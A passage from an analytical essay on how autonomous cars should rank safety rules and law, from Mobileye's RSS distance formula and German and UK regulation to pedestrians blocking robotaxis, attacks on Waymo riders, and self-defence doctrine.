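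A strict ranking stays usable if the top rule is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the car is keeping a certain distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked out that distance. All three were at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted a proof of safety because road testing was too slow. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

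Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, starts from five common-sense rules. A car should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It should treat right of way as something others give and it does not take, be careful where it cannot see far, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The model then turns each rule into mathematics. For the first, the minimum distance to the car in front is

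d = [vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)]₊

where

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most the front car might brake;
- the small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the fourth is the distance the front car covers while it brakes. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 23 metres.

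The proof goes step by step through time, starting with the rear car at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate by no more than a during its response time and must then brake by at least b until it is safe again or has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this, so every dangerous period ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe distance. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars following one another with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and extended the guarantee to working Python code.

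The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. If engineers set B very high, this assumption almost never fails, but the autonomous car has to keep a longer gap. With B at infinity, it must allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, and needs 35 metres in the example instead of 23. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. Whoever chooses B still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because B determines how unlikely an emergency stop must be before the car may ignore it.

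For the broken-down lorry, RSS determines where the car should stop and how much room it needs if it crosses the solid line. Suppose the car passes the lorry at 18 km/h while another car approaches at 50 km/h. If the approaching driver brakes at only 3 metres per second squared and the other figures stay the same, the two cars must be at least 51 metres apart. RSS does not determine whether a 40-minute wait justifies crossing the line.

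Mobileye still uses RSS in its driving software. The model also influenced a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, which lists the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but does not set their values.

### When a car may break the traffic code

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues looked for the missing ranking in existing law. The group included Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and collaborators at Ford. They argue that the law already balances safety against mobility, and that it includes court decisions and legal defences as well as the traffic code.

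The most important of these is the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits breaking a law but argues there was no reasonable alternative. In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it on purpose, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court found that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

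D'Amato and colleagues set out four principles. Principle 0 is that the car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. Principle 1 lets the car break the traffic code if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful path would do so, obeying the code would cause greater harm, and nobody else's safety suffers. Otherwise, Principle 2A requires the car to obey every explicit rule, even those that human drivers routinely break. Principle 2B lets the car interpret vague wording, such as "when safe to do so", in a way that keeps traffic moving, provided that the risk is reasonable.

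To put this into a planner, they draw three zones around the car. If something enters the outermost zone, the car may make the ride uncomfortable. The middle zone marks the distance that the duty of care requires, and the innermost marks an imminent collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line and the car cannot stop in time. If the other lane is empty, the car swerves across the line, then returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

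Gerdes defended this choice in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He argued that people who obey the rules should be able to expect that a driverless car will not involve them in someone else's accident, and that no car can reliably work out in an instant which of two crashes would do less harm. Both points are reasonable, but the principles treat all collisions alike, so a dented door counts the same as a death. They also forbid the car to enter the oncoming driver's middle zone, where there may be no collision, so a car that followed them literally would have to hit the pedestrian to avoid a near miss with another driver.

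D'Amato and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They warn that too large a middle zone would rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they criticise RSS for demanding more distance than the law does. Setting the size of the zone therefore also requires someone to decide how much risk is reasonable.

The exception in Principle 1 is too narrow to cover the lorry. No collision is imminent, so the car may not break the code to get past. If the local code allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction, Principle 2B lets the car treat the lorry as one, much as D'Amato and colleagues do with a double-parked vehicle. Britain's Highway Code has such an exception for stationary vehicles. If the local code has none, the car waits, and the company's remedy is to ask the regulator to change the rule.

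In January 2023 Gerdes said that Ford was using the principles to develop requirements for automated vehicles, and he hoped other companies would adopt them. But a few months earlier Ford had turned towards driver assistance and withdrawn its support from Argo AI, which was developing its driverless cars and ran the robotaxi programme most likely to test the principles.

### What the law asks

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving explicitly ranks what a car must protect. A driverless car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If the system cannot avoid harming some legally protected interest, it must consider the importance of the interests at stake and put human life first, above property and animals. If human lives are at risk either way, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The law does not specify whether the car may count how many lives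 are at stake, or how small a risk to life must be before another interest can outweigh it.

German law also covers the lorry case, but it leaves the exception to a person instead of building it into the planner. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition and suggest a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act allows for some infractions, but even one gives the government grounds to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", and it cannot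 authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026.

That month, the Department for Transport's draft statement of safety principles (2026) set the standard that cars should be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but no safer, which is stricter than matching the average driver. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Instead, it chose ten principles about behaviour. For example, cars should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, interact safely with emergency services, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

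The draft does not rank the ten principles. A company whose car must choose between obeying a traffic law and reducing a risk would have to set its own order, a decision that Censi and colleagues wanted to take away from engineers. The consultation closed on 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). In October, the trade association techUK backed the standard but asked for more guidance and for flexible application of the principles. techUK expected a further consultation, on the wider regulatory framework, around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, 2026).

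The United States has had no uniform federal test of how a driverless car behaves, and companies have had to follow a patchwork of state laws. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described a plan to change that. The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies", with tests objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes. It scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026 and aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation is also putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an SAE consortium to gather data and develop a national standard. Stillman's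 *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* explains that, in the meantime, NHTSA will keep handling individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

Objective tests suit situations with one right answer, such as stopping for a school bus. For a test based on the broken-down lorry, the regulator would have to specify how long the car may wait and how close an oncoming vehicle may be when the car pulls out. The regulator would then be deciding how much risk to accept for a shorter delay.

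## A person who stands in front of the car

A car whose rules rank people's safety first must wait for as long as someone stands in front of it. Its software has detected the pedestrian, classified them correctly and stopped the car in time. In the simplest version of the case, nobody attacks the passenger, and the only difficulty is that the pedestrian knows the car will wait.

### The game of chicken

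In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used the game in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) to analyse what happens when the paths of a pedestrian and a driverless car cross. A UC Santa Cruz news release quotes him as saying that "pedestrians routinely play the game of chicken" when they cross a street.

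The table shows the game with invented payoffs, first for the pedestrian and then for the people in the car.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. Which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball writes that pedestrians on most streets give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

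Suppose the car fails to yield with probability q. Stepping out then has an expected value of (1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000, or 1 − 1,001q, and waiting is worth 0. If drivers fail to yield 1% of the time, stepping out is worth about −9, so a sensible pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to yield, stepping out is worth +1. The break-even point is a failure rate of 1 in 1,001, so even rare failures to yield are enough to keep people on the kerb.

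A player can win the game of chicken by convincing the other player that he will never swerve. Millard-Ball compares this player to a sociopath who would rather die than lose. A company that promises its cars will always brake for people has made the opposite commitment, and pedestrians can take advantage of it.

The car can't always keep this commitment, because it needs room to brake. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with a half-second delay before braking, it would hit someone who stepped out 15 metres ahead at about 35 km/h, however good its software. But a person who walks up to a car stopped at a red light faces almost none of this risk.

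Pedestrians also need to know that the car is driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to arrive slowly, so people would be unsure which cars had a human driver and might keep waiting. In the invented example, if a share s of cars always yields and the rest fail 1% of the time, the average failure rate is 0.01 × (1 − s). Stepping out in front of a random car is then worth the risk only when s is above about 90%, so people might wait until that point. This uncertainty gives a Waymo car little protection, because the sensors on its roof are conspicuous.

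The formula leaves out the law, ordinary courtesy and the cameras on the car. If these add a penalty k for getting in the way, stepping out is worth 1 − 1,001q − k, and people with a k above 1 will stay on the kerb even if the car is certain to yield. For most people k is probably high enough to deter them, which would help explain how Waymo completes 1.5 million rides a month in California.

The gain also varies from person to person. Someone who saves a few seconds might gain 1, but someone who resents robotaxis, or wants something from the passenger, might gain 20. For that person, stepping in front of a driver who fails to yield 1% of the time is worth about +10. People like this also bother human drivers, but a car that always yields removes the small risk they face.

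Millard-Ball predicted that driverless cars would be slow in dense city centres and that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give pedestrians more street space. In UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, he said he wanted to test his theory by stepping in front of a driverless car but always noticed them too late.

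One early experiment found little sign of bullying. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, so the car looked empty, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as people were about to cross. But these people were meeting an apparently empty car for the first time, while the pedestrians Millard-Ball describes have learned that such cars always stop.

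### Three people who got in the way

In autumn 2024 a Waymo car carrying a woman who gave her name as Amina V. stopped at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco. A man stood in front of it, left and came back with a second man, and the two demanded her phone number. She repeatedly asked them to move and told them they were holding up traffic. She told KQED, a local public broadcaster, that the exchange lasted a few minutes and that she was afraid more men would crowd around. Meanwhile, the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly.

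When the men left, the car still did not move. Amina V. pressed the support button, and staff asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police. The car then drove on. The game of chicken explains the delay only while the men were blocking the car. After that, either the software had not resumed the trip by itself, or Waymo's staff wanted to check on her first.

Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" and said it was providing about 100,000 rides a week in three cities. KQED noted a second video from the previous few weeks, in which two people drew on a stalled Waymo car with a man and his dog inside. If "a few weeks" means three, there were two filmed incidents in about 300,000 rides, or one in 150,000. At the same very rough rate, California's rides in September 2026 would have included about ten filmed incidents, plus any that nobody filmed.

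In Denver, a Waymo investigator told police of about 30 incidents in which the same man obstructed the company's cars and threw eggs at them, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Waymo had only dozens of cars in the city when it opened there in September 2026, so this is close to one incident per car. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the man's car is registered to a firm that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. This suggests a motive but does not establish one.

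Also in September 2026, a man was filmed apparently testing Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. He jumped out in front of it from behind a pole, ran alongside it and then tried again. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped every time. A Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes to pass. An investment commentator who shared the video argued that robotaxis can't get away from someone who means harm, and that this is probably a design flaw.

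The man risked his life on very little evidence. To be 95% confident that a car fails to yield less than once in 1,001 attempts, someone would need to see it stop about 3,000 times in a row. People may become confident after watching a few clips. A software update could also change how the car responds.

Yielding can also endanger people in the vehicles behind. In August 2026 a Waymo car in Denver stopped in a travel lane where there was no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that the driver of the van behind stopped in time, but another driver hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries, and police cited the one who hit the van. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting on the kerb and then crossed safely. The van driver said he saw nobody crossing when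 the Waymo stopped.

In that case, the car gave way to a pedestrian who had done nothing wrong and, by Waymo's account, had not yet stepped into the road. The two men in San Francisco, by contrast, were trying to keep the car from leaving. Software that could tell these situations apart might have alerted Waymo's staff sooner, but it would not have given the car a safe way past the men.

### Whether a car may edge through

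A human driver in the same position might creep forward to make the men move. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether it would ever be acceptable to program a highly automated vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who stayed put. They also asked how, if so, to limit this to appropriate circumstances.

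The Commissions asked similar questions about mounting the pavement and exceeding the speed limit. Highways Magazine's *driverless car consultation sparks debate* quotes them explaining that these were sample questions about the broader issue of when automated vehicles should depart from the rules.

In their 2019 analysis, the Commissions counted 125 respondents who engaged with the question. About 60 were strongly against edging through, and about 30 made arguments for it, mostly with limits or safeguards. These people and organisations chose to respond, so the numbers do not measure public opinion.

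Many opponents found the idea shocking. One called it a "crazy question", and another thought it amounted to asking whether cars should be able to hit pedestrians. Several raised the danger to disabled people. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging only if the sensors could stop the car before any contact, because some people cannot see or hear the car coming or move out of its way. Professor John Parkin argued that cities are for people, and that letting a car edge through people implies it has equal or greater rights.

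Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study how pedestrians and driverless cars interact, gave the strongest support. He argued that a car must be able to make a "credible threat" to hit people or penalize them in some other way. Otherwise, other road users would learn that it was completely safe and take priority every time, and the car would make no progress at all. The car would hardly ever have to carry out the threat, but its programming would have to include a small probability of doing so.

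Fox's proposal keeps q in the formula above 1 in 1,001. Suppose someone blocks a car once in every 10,000 rides. At California's September volume, that would happen about 150 times a month. If each blocking carried a 1 in 1,001 chance of hitting the person, cars would hit about two people a year. An effective threat would reduce blockings and therefore injuries, but it can deter only people who know about it and are able to move. A deaf person with their back to the car, or a drunk person lying in the road, would face the same risk without having chosen it.

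Fox's prediction that a completely safe car would make no progress also looks too strong. Robotaxis complete many trips in cities without a policy of occasionally hitting people. His argument is more persuasive as a warning about a future when driverless cars are common and more people have learned to exploit them.

Wayve, a British driverless technology company, expected edging to be necessary in most urban centres because of how people already behave, and called for public engagement and rigorous testing. Two other respondents, the driverless car developer FiveAI and the law firm Mills & Reeve, thought pedestrians could reasonably expect some risk of injury if they got in a car's way, as they do now with human drivers. Both stressed that speeds would be low.

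Two respondents made narrower distinctions. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging where pedestrians were moving and could get past the vehicle, but not where they were standing still. That would help a car at a busy crossing, but not one blocked by a man standing in front of it. Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately letting the car touch them, which it thought was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

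A car that followed Apollo's distinction would always stop before contact, so its approach would be a bluff. The bluff could work on someone who had not noticed the car, or who would feel rude staying put. It would probably fail against someone who had seen videos of the same model stopping. A slow approach also leaves the car less room to stop if the person stumbles, and a passenger may not want to be driven closer to a man who is already frightening her.

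The Commissions did not rule on edging through in the 2019 analysis. They concluded that a digital highway code with precise rules for every situation was impossible, and that regulators could set out broad principles instead. They encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to self-driving vehicles. One possible model was a Singapore working group that brings the two together under a respected independent chair. A Singapore technical document from January 2019 ranks road rules by importance, putting safety first and traffic flow second. Under that ranking, a car would again have to wait for someone standing in the road.

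### How assertive the cars have become

By 2014 Google had made its test cars more assertive so that other motorists could not take advantage of them. In late 2025 a Waymo product manager told The Wall Street Journal that the company had continued to make its cars more assertive, and that this had been necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

An assertive car can take its turn at a junction, or keep moving when a pedestrian on the kerb shows no sign of crossing. Both behaviours discourage people from assuming that it will always let them go first. In the formula, deterrence depends on the pedestrian's estimate of q, and a car that hesitates less may raise that estimate without hitting anyone more often. But the car may misread a person who is about to step out.

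In the Denver crash, a Waymo van came to a complete stop for a person on the kerb, which shows that Waymo's cars can still be more cautious than the drivers around them. If the van had driven past, it might not have been stationary when the next driver arrived, but a pedestrian who stepped out early would have had less protection. A single crash does not show whether stopping or driving past is safer overall.

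None of this makes much difference once somebody is standing against the bumper. An assertive car can drive on without giving way to a person who has not yet entered the road, but after that it can only wait, make a noise, move away or touch the person.

### Horns, water and reversing

Sounding the horn is the mildest option. It helps when the person has not noticed the car or does not realise that it is waiting to move. The engineering company Amey suggested to the Commissions that cars could announce this, as reversing lorries do. A person who is blocking the car on purpose already knows that it is waiting to move, but the horn may still attract witnesses. It could also provoke the person or draw a bigger audience.

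Apollo suggested increasingly strident alerts or spraying water ahead of the car, "for the sake of provoking debate". Water would fit Fox's argument better than a collision does, because his credible threat only has to impose some penalty. If getting wet is worth −2 to a pedestrian, the value of stepping out falls from +1 to −1, and the car can carry out the threat every time without seriously hurting anyone. But a person who gains 20 by blocking the car would put up with getting wet, and a company that sprayed a child or a wheelchair user by mistake would struggle to justify it.

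Reversing takes the car away from the person without threatening them, but it needs a clear road behind. Amina V. told the men that they were holding up traffic, so her car probably could not reverse. Even on a quiet street, a car cannot safely reverse much faster than a person can run, and it may back towards a cyclist or a child. Reversing makes most sense as a short move to make enough room to turn or steer round the person.

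Many respondents, including the Automobile Association and the cyclists' organisation Cycling UK, thought that a car that needed to edge through pedestrians should hand control to a person inside. This might work in a private car with a licensed driver on board, but a robotaxi passenger may be unable to drive, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

Operators could also keep their cars away from places where trouble is likely. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers suggested that traffic alerts could help cars avoid areas with many pedestrians. Amina V. made a similar suggestion about the Tenderloin and parts of SoMa, two central districts of San Francisco. Avoiding such areas might reduce incidents, but the people who live there would get worse service because of what a few others had done. It also would not protect against someone who drives around looking for robotaxis, as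 the man in Denver did.

### Prosecution

A legal penalty can deter people from blocking a car that always yields, without making the car dangerous. If the chance of punishment is c and the loss from punishment is F, blocking the car is no longer worthwhile when c × F exceeds the gain. If F is 100, a chance above 1% deters someone who gains 1, but deterring someone who gains 20 takes a chance above 20%.

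Cameras on the car make it easier to prove what happened. In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars over three days in June, and the cars' cameras had recorded every incident. He pleaded not guilty. An earlier prosecution may not have deterred another man, whom the same office charged in August 2025 over damage to several Waymo cars, one of which had a passenger inside. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, prosecutors alleged that he did this while on release in other cases, including one that involved a Waymo.

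The San Francisco charges were for damage to the cars. In Denver, police had photographs and video of the man and had identified his car, but prosecutors initially declined to bring charges. A spokesman for the district attorney explained, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Jalopnik reports that a deputy district attorney called the eggings a civil matter, and that Waymo wanted charges in seven of the cases.

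Waymo estimated that it lost about $2,000 from having to take the cars out of service and clean them. If that covers all 30 incidents, it is less than $70 each. The figure does not include the delay to anyone waiting for one of the cars or stuck in traffic behind it. The prosecutors' explanation was about damage to the vehicles, not about holding them in place. Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office later said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop him. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that on 3 December 2026 officials were still investigating whether he had committed a crime.

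An offence of obstructing a driverless car would avoid the argument about damage. The 2018 consultation by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had a chapter on interference with automated vehicles, and several respondents proposed new offences when answering its question about edging through pedestrians. Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, suggested laws like American bans on jaywalking, with sensor data from the cars as evidence. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, strongly opposed any law that would stop people crossing roads where they want. A group of rights of way managers added that most rural roads in Britain have no footway, so people have to walk on the carriageway.

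These objections apply to a general ban on getting in a car's way. Kennedys, a law firm, suggested criminal sanctions for pedestrians who deliberately obstruct traffic, which would not affect ordinary crossing and walking. A court would have to decide whether the obstruction was deliberate, but it could watch the whole recording and hear from the people involved, whereas the car has to respond within seconds. The penalty would come too late to help a passenger who is already stuck, so the law could protect her only by deterring the person from blocking the car.

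## Carjacking, robbery and self-defence

Carjackers normally threaten the driver, but a robotaxi has none, so someone who stops one can only try to drive it away, rob the people inside, or attack them. California's carjacking law can still apply, because it covers taking a vehicle by force or fear from a passenger's immediate presence. The two best-documented attempts to steal a Waymo failed, but riders have been shut inside for up to ten minutes while people punched or smashed the windows.

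### Stealing the car

Shortly after midnight on 2 January 2025, police in downtown Los Angeles found a man in the driver's seat of a stopped Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *Man taken into custody after trying to drive off in a Waymo* (2025) reports that he had got in on the front passenger's side and moved across, and appeared to be under the influence. He refused to get out, and officers approached behind a riot shield. According to the Los Angeles Times, a police officer said the man was free to go at the scene, but ABC7's *Man arrested after attempting to hijack self-driving Waymo taxi in downtown LA* (2025) and Jalopnik's *Man Attempts To Hijack Self-Driving Taxi, Gets Ride From The LAPD Instead* (2025) report an arrest.

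Waymo said that an unauthorised person cannot switch off the automated driving system and drive the car by hand. If someone sits in the driver's seat, support staff can tell them to leave and end the ride, and if they refuse, a response team works with the police. LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024) describes an earlier attempt by another man, in March 2024. He got into a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger and tried to put it into "Drive", but could not work the controls. A Waymo employee warned him over the car's speaker, then called the police, who arrested him.

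In January 2025 Waymo counted "only a handful" of attempted thefts in about 5 million rides, or one per million rides if a handful means five. A thief attacking an empty car poses no dilemma, because the car can stay where it is until the police come. But the feature that stops thieves from driving the car away also stops riders from taking the wheel to escape an attacker.

### Attacks on riders

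In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed the street in front of them, turned back and began screaming. In a March 2026 New York Times article, Griffith reports that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the riders for giving money to a robot. The man also tried to open the locked doors, so getting out and running seemed unsafe.

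The riders called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes. By then bystanders were cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account. Fulop thought a window would eventually have broken.

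On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco's Marina District while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report, the car stayed still after one man took hold of it, and the men then smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked support staff to move the car, but they declined. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes, Watson could not sound the horn, and the windscreen shattered in front of him. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared the men would kill him.

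Watson later asked Waymo for the car's video, and the company refused. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", a property offence. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Cameras deter attackers less if the victim cannot get the recording and the company does not want to press charges.

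Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, had a similar experience but thought better of the car. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told Griffith he had felt safe, partly because the cameras were recording the men. He also thought a human driver might have panicked, escalated the confrontation or made him hand over his wallet.

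Amina Green, the technologist and writer whom KQED called Amina V., later said that she had "felt like a sitting duck" when two men blocked her car in 2024. She still concluded that a Waymo was safer than ordinary ride-hailing, because some of her human drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable.

The encounter with the men on e-bikes is the closest thing to a well-documented robbery attempt. In autumn 2024, a man at a traffic light in San Francisco pulled a knife beside a stopped Waymo, waved it at the rider, shrugged and walked away. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* found no reports at that time of a robotaxi rider suffering a robbery or violent assault.

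*拦车抢劫还能这么干？*, a post on the Chinese motoring blog 智行汽车 (2026), later repeated one rider's account of a completed robbery in San Francisco. The rider said that robbers broke both front windows and punched him three times, and that Waymo offered him five free rides. The post cites no police report and gives no street or exact date, so it does not establish that a robbery took place, and it could even be a distorted version of the attack on Watson.

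### What Waymo has changed

In 2024 Waymo told riders who felt threatened to call 911, and warned that the car "may remain stationary until police arrive at the scene". Waymo could also address bystanders through an external speaker. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a regulatory filing from January, riders can now sound the horn themselves and use an on-screen prompt to say that they need help urgently. Staff can also arrange another Waymo if something interrupts a trip. Yet four months after the filing, Watson could not sound the horn. Perhaps his car did not have the feature, or he could not find it while two men were breaking the glass.

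The filing went to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state. In August, CPUC (2026) told Waymo that a company's safety plan must explain how the company will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, "such as hostile individuals". This requires the company to have a procedure, but not necessarily one that gets the rider away.

Waymo's position on moving the car appears not to have changed. In November 2026, when the company was promoting its service as a safer way for women to travel, the car could still stay where it was until help arrived. The promotion made Chemello (2026) queasy, in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*.

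Waymo does act on danger inside its cars. On 3 September 2026, it detected a firearm in a car in San Francisco, pulled the car over and alerted emergency services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had ‘ghost gun’*. Police found a loaded assault-style rifle and took two young riders into custody. Stopping and calling the police worked well there because the people who might be dangerous were in the car, but when they are outside it, the same response keeps the rider within their reach.

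### What self-defence requires

After the attack on Fulop, SFist asked whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit the attacker. A human driver who did that could plead self-defence or defence of the passengers. Details vary by jurisdiction, but the defence usually requires an imminent unlawful threat, necessary and proportionate force, and a reasonable belief that these conditions are met.

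Cameras can show that someone is hitting a window, but not always whether that person is making an unlawful threat. A friend may bang on the glass because the rider has left a phone behind. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it driving over their hoses. Speech sometimes helps, as when Fulop's attacker said he wanted to kill the riders, but software that can transcribe those words still has to distinguish a threat from a drunken joke.

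Imminence is easier to judge, since the car already predicts where people will be over the next few seconds and doesn't need to predict anything when someone is punching the window. But the man with the knife in 2024 also looked like an imminent threat until he shrugged and left.

Whether force is necessary depends on what else would work. Waymo's staff judged that locked doors would protect Fulop, and the doors did. To make that judgement, software would need to estimate how long the glass will last, when the police will arrive and how determined the attacker is. It could estimate the first two reasonably well. Some American states, though not California, also require people to retreat before using deadly force if they can do so safely. Driving away is a retreat, but the car can kill anyone in its path.

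Unlike a person, the software can calculate how fast the car would hit someone and roughly how badly this would hurt them, which helps in judging whether the force is proportionate. But a Jaguar I-PACE, the model in most of Waymo's fleet, weighs over two tonnes, and someone who falls under it can die even at walking pace. A court could therefore treat driving into a person as deadly force, which the law generally allows only against a threat of death or serious injury, or against certain violent crimes. Spraying graffiti on the car would not justify such force, but smashing the windows around a rider might. That would depend on what the attackers seemed likely to do next, which the software cannot calculate from their speed and position.

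American law generally requires that a reasonable person in the same position would have believed force was necessary. English law accepts an honest belief, even an unreasonable one, but the force must be reasonable given that belief. Under either test, a person who was mistaken can still have a defence. Software estimates the probability of an attack, and neither test specifies how high that probability must be to justify force.

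It is also unclear who could claim a defence. The car could not, because it is not a legal person. A rider who pressed a button to make it drive forward could claim self-defence, but would also have to answer for a mistake, and may be drunk, terrified or 15 years old. A support worker who sent the car forward could claim to be defending someone else, based on what they saw through the cameras and heard on the phone call. If the car acted by itself, the company would have to defend a decision that its engineers made months earlier, without having seen the attacker.

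California's Supreme Court considered a cruder decision of this kind in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). A man had rigged a pistol to fire when someone opened his garage door, and it shot a teenage intruder in the face. The court upheld his conviction for assault, reasoning that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas a mechanical device has no discretion. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because a robotaxi has cameras on every side, can stop after a few centimetres and can take instructions from a person. But the company would have to prove that its software exercises discretion well enough to justify the risk.

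### Two drivers who escaped

In the English case of *R v Willer* (1986), a gang of youths surrounded a car and threatened to kill the driver and his passenger. The driver escaped by driving slowly across the pavement and into a shopping precinct. Prosecutors charged him with reckless driving, and he pleaded guilty after the trial judge refused to let the jury consider necessity. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that the jury should have decided whether the threats had forced him to drive as he did. Later cases called this defence duress of circumstances.

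Willer's offence was driving where cars are not allowed, so his case supports breaking traffic rules to escape, but not running people over. Engineers could reproduce his choice with a rule hierarchy that ranks protecting a passenger above staying off the pavement, provided the pavement is clear. The exceptional driving principles from Stanford and Ford would not allow this choice, because they let a car break the traffic code only to avoid a collision or make it less severe.

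A New York case from September 2013 was much more violent. Motorcyclists surrounded a Range Rover on a Manhattan highway after it bumped one of their bikes. Alexian Lien was driving, with his wife and two-year-old daughter in the car. Police said riders damaged the car and slashed its tyres. Lien accelerated away and ran over a motorcyclist, Edwin Mieses, paralysing him. Other riders chased the family for miles, dragged Lien out and beat him. Prosecutors charged several of the riders but not Lien.

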